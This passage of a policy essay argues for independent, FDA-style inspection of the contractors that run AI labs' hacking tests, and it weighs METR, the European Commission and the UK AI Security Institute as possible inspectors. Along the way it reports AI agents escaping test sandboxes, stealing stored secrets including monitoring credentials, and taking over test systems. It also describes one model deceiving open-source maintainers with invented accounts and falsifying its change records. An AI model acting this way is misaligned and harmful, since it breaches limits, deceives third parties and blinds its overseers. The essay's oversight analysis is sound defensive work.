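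The main weakness was the limited scope. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 as the date a model first gained administrator access to the package store, but METR wasn't allowed to check whether a model had gained access earlier. METR also couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, how far the break-in had spread, or how well the company had investigated and repaired it.

These limits left out one of the most alarming episodes. According to OpenAI, on July 19 its agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring, and took over part of the system running the tests. noze points out that nobody outside the company has verified this account. METR had signs that the agents had gone further after July 13, but it had no right to investigate those signs. When FDA inspectors find serious problems, they ask the center whether to widen the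 inspection, and the firm doesn't get to decide.

The investigators were also short of time and delegated much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the breach. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. It would be safer to use a model from a company that isn't under investigation and to have a person check a sample of its work.

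### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's investigation of the break-ins at Irregular is broader, since METR can look beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic says the investigation will also cover the January break-in, which the company has studied in less depth than the other three. METR needs Anthropic's agreement to continue past the first eight weeks, but the company says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

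Anthropic found the January break-in only when it had to prepare for an outsider's questions, so the investigation had one useful result before it began.

But Irregular had evidence that Anthropic may not have, such as the network's settings and Irregular's dealings with other labs. Anthropic's description of METR's access mentions Anthropic's transcripts and staff, not Irregular's. Unless Irregular cooperates, METR may learn what Anthropic believed about the internet connection but not what Irregular believed. An FDA inspector with the same problem could ask the center to order a visit to the CRO.

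### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI labs of any authority considered here. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, using an interface or the source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

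Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to earlier reports, the Commission had already asked the two companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research bars the Commission from inspecting such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a finished model but not an accident during its testing. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Commission has a reasonable case for inspecting these tests,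 but a court may have to settle the question.

The Act is also poorly suited to overseeing contractors, because these duties fall on the company that develops the model. The Commission could ask Anthropic for its agreement with Irregular and any network logs Anthropic holds, but getting Irregular's own files would be harder. A lab that keeps copies of its contractor's logs would protect itself and make such an investigation easier. The reported plan also covers only two of the four labs whose models broke into real systems from Irregular's tests, while an inspection of Irregular would have covered all four.

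| | FDA inspection of a CRO | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | FDA | OpenAI and METR | Anthropic and METR | Commission |
| Who controls the scope | FDA, which can widen it | OpenAI set the dates | The agreement, which needs both sides' consent to extend | Commission, within the limits of the Act |
| Access to the contractor's own records | Yes | No contractor involved | None announced | Mainly through the lab |
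| Possible consequences | Letters, rejection of data, fines, prosecution | Published findings | Published findings | Fines and limits on sale |

Voluntary pledges add little to these powers. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines, and Google and Meta didn't sign it. A signatory can still decide that an outside test isn't appropriate in its case, and no inspector can overrule it. The alerts would be more useful if contractors also promised to share them, since contractors know which labs use the same tests.

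### A government tester can fail too

The UK's AI Security Institute is a plausible inspector of contractors because it has technical staff, tests models from several labs and doesn't depend on those labs for its income. But in the summer of 2026, models also escaped the limits of the institute's own hacking tests.

In the worst incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented accounts based on real people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the model denied it, rewrote the record of its changes to make them look harmless, and used a second account to support itself (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in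 the real world.

The institute had taken some precautions that Irregular had not, and it had given the models internet access on purpose. A model under test still deceived the people running the open-source project without their consent.

The institute reported its failure candidly, but a public body investigating itself decides which of its records to search and when to stop, just as a company does. It may also worry about losing funding or the labs' cooperation.

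US drug regulation doesn't exempt the government's own research. The FDA inspects trials at hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs under the same program it uses for companies. It notifies the department's own research oversight office beforehand but still does the inspection itself. The UK could similarly let the institute inspect contractors while another body inspects the institute. That body could be a similar institute in another country, although two institutes that inspect each other might go easy on each other. A separate national regulator with a few borrowed experts would be more independent.

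### Is there enough expertise?

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified people. The FDA needs up to a year to train an inspector to work alone, and then often loses people to better-paid or less tiring jobs. A government agency would find it even harder to match AI labs' salaries.

Much of an inspection doesn't require the skills of a top AI researcher. FDA inspectors leave the scientific judgment to reviewers at headquarters and concentrate on whether people did what they agreed to do. An inspector of AI tests could ask for the latest connection test, compare the number of runs with the cloud bill, and check that the person who was supposed to approve the network did so. People with experience in computer security or auditing could learn to do this work. Specialists would help with harder questions, such as whether a model had falsified its transcripts.

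There are also far fewer places to inspect. The FDA oversees hundreds of thousands of investigators, whereas only a small number of firms build dangerous hacking tests for the leading labs. A team of about ten inspectors could probably visit every firm each year, which the FDA can't do for trial sites.

These visits would be better at finding neglect than fraud. Stone visited Cetero for years and didn't discover the misconduct, because staff were hiding it. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Irregular was hiding the open connection. A visitor who asked for proof that the network was sealed would probably have found the fault on the first day. To find fraud, the authority would need to give contractors' staff a safe way to report it. Briscoe's call led the FDA to re-examine records it had seen many times.

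### Would inspections delay releases?

Labs could object that they release models too often to wait for an inspector. The FDA usually gives five days' notice of an inspection, which is longer than the two or three days a contractor may have to finish its tests. If an inspector had to approve each set of runs, either the release would be delayed or the inspection would become a formality.

It would be better to inspect the contractor between jobs, with occasional unannounced visits during a test. A lab would then have to wait only if the inspector found a problem serious enough to justify the delay, such as an open route to the internet. The authority should be able to order the contractor to stop using a faulty network immediately. The FDA already has a similar power over drug trials, the clinical hold, which it can impose without first finishing a long investigation.

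The follow-up also has to be quick. Almost three years passed between Briscoe's call and the FDA's final agreement with Cetero. In that time, an AI lab would replace its models several times, so a finding that late would apply mostly to models few people still used. A fixed deadline for a first public report, perhaps 30 days, would make the inspection useful even if the full analysis took longer.

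### Keeping secrets without hiding failures

Labs also have good reasons to fear leaks. Inspectors may see unreleased models, unpatched software flaws and plans for new products. A government that collects such material from several labs would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors can reduce this risk by examining most of the evidence on the lab's premises and taking away only what they need to support a finding. The law can punish anyone who discloses a trade secret, as it does in drug regulation.

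The Cetero case shows the opposite danger, that an authority may disclose too little. The FDA refused to name the affected drugs because it considered their connection with the laboratory confidential commercial information. In a ProPublica investigation carried by Scientific American, David Kessler, a former head of the agency, said that its review should have been public because otherwise it was "just a black box." More openness was clearly possible, since the EMA published its reasoning about the drugs it reviewed, including why it left some on the market.

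An authority for AI tests should therefore decide in advance what it will always publish. At a minimum, this should include the contractor's name, the period when its tests were faulty, the models affected and whether the labs have repeated the tests. The authority can delay publication until the contractor has closed any route an attacker might use. The labs' methods and details of their unreleased products can stay secret, because customers don't need them to judge whether a released model's safety results are still valid.
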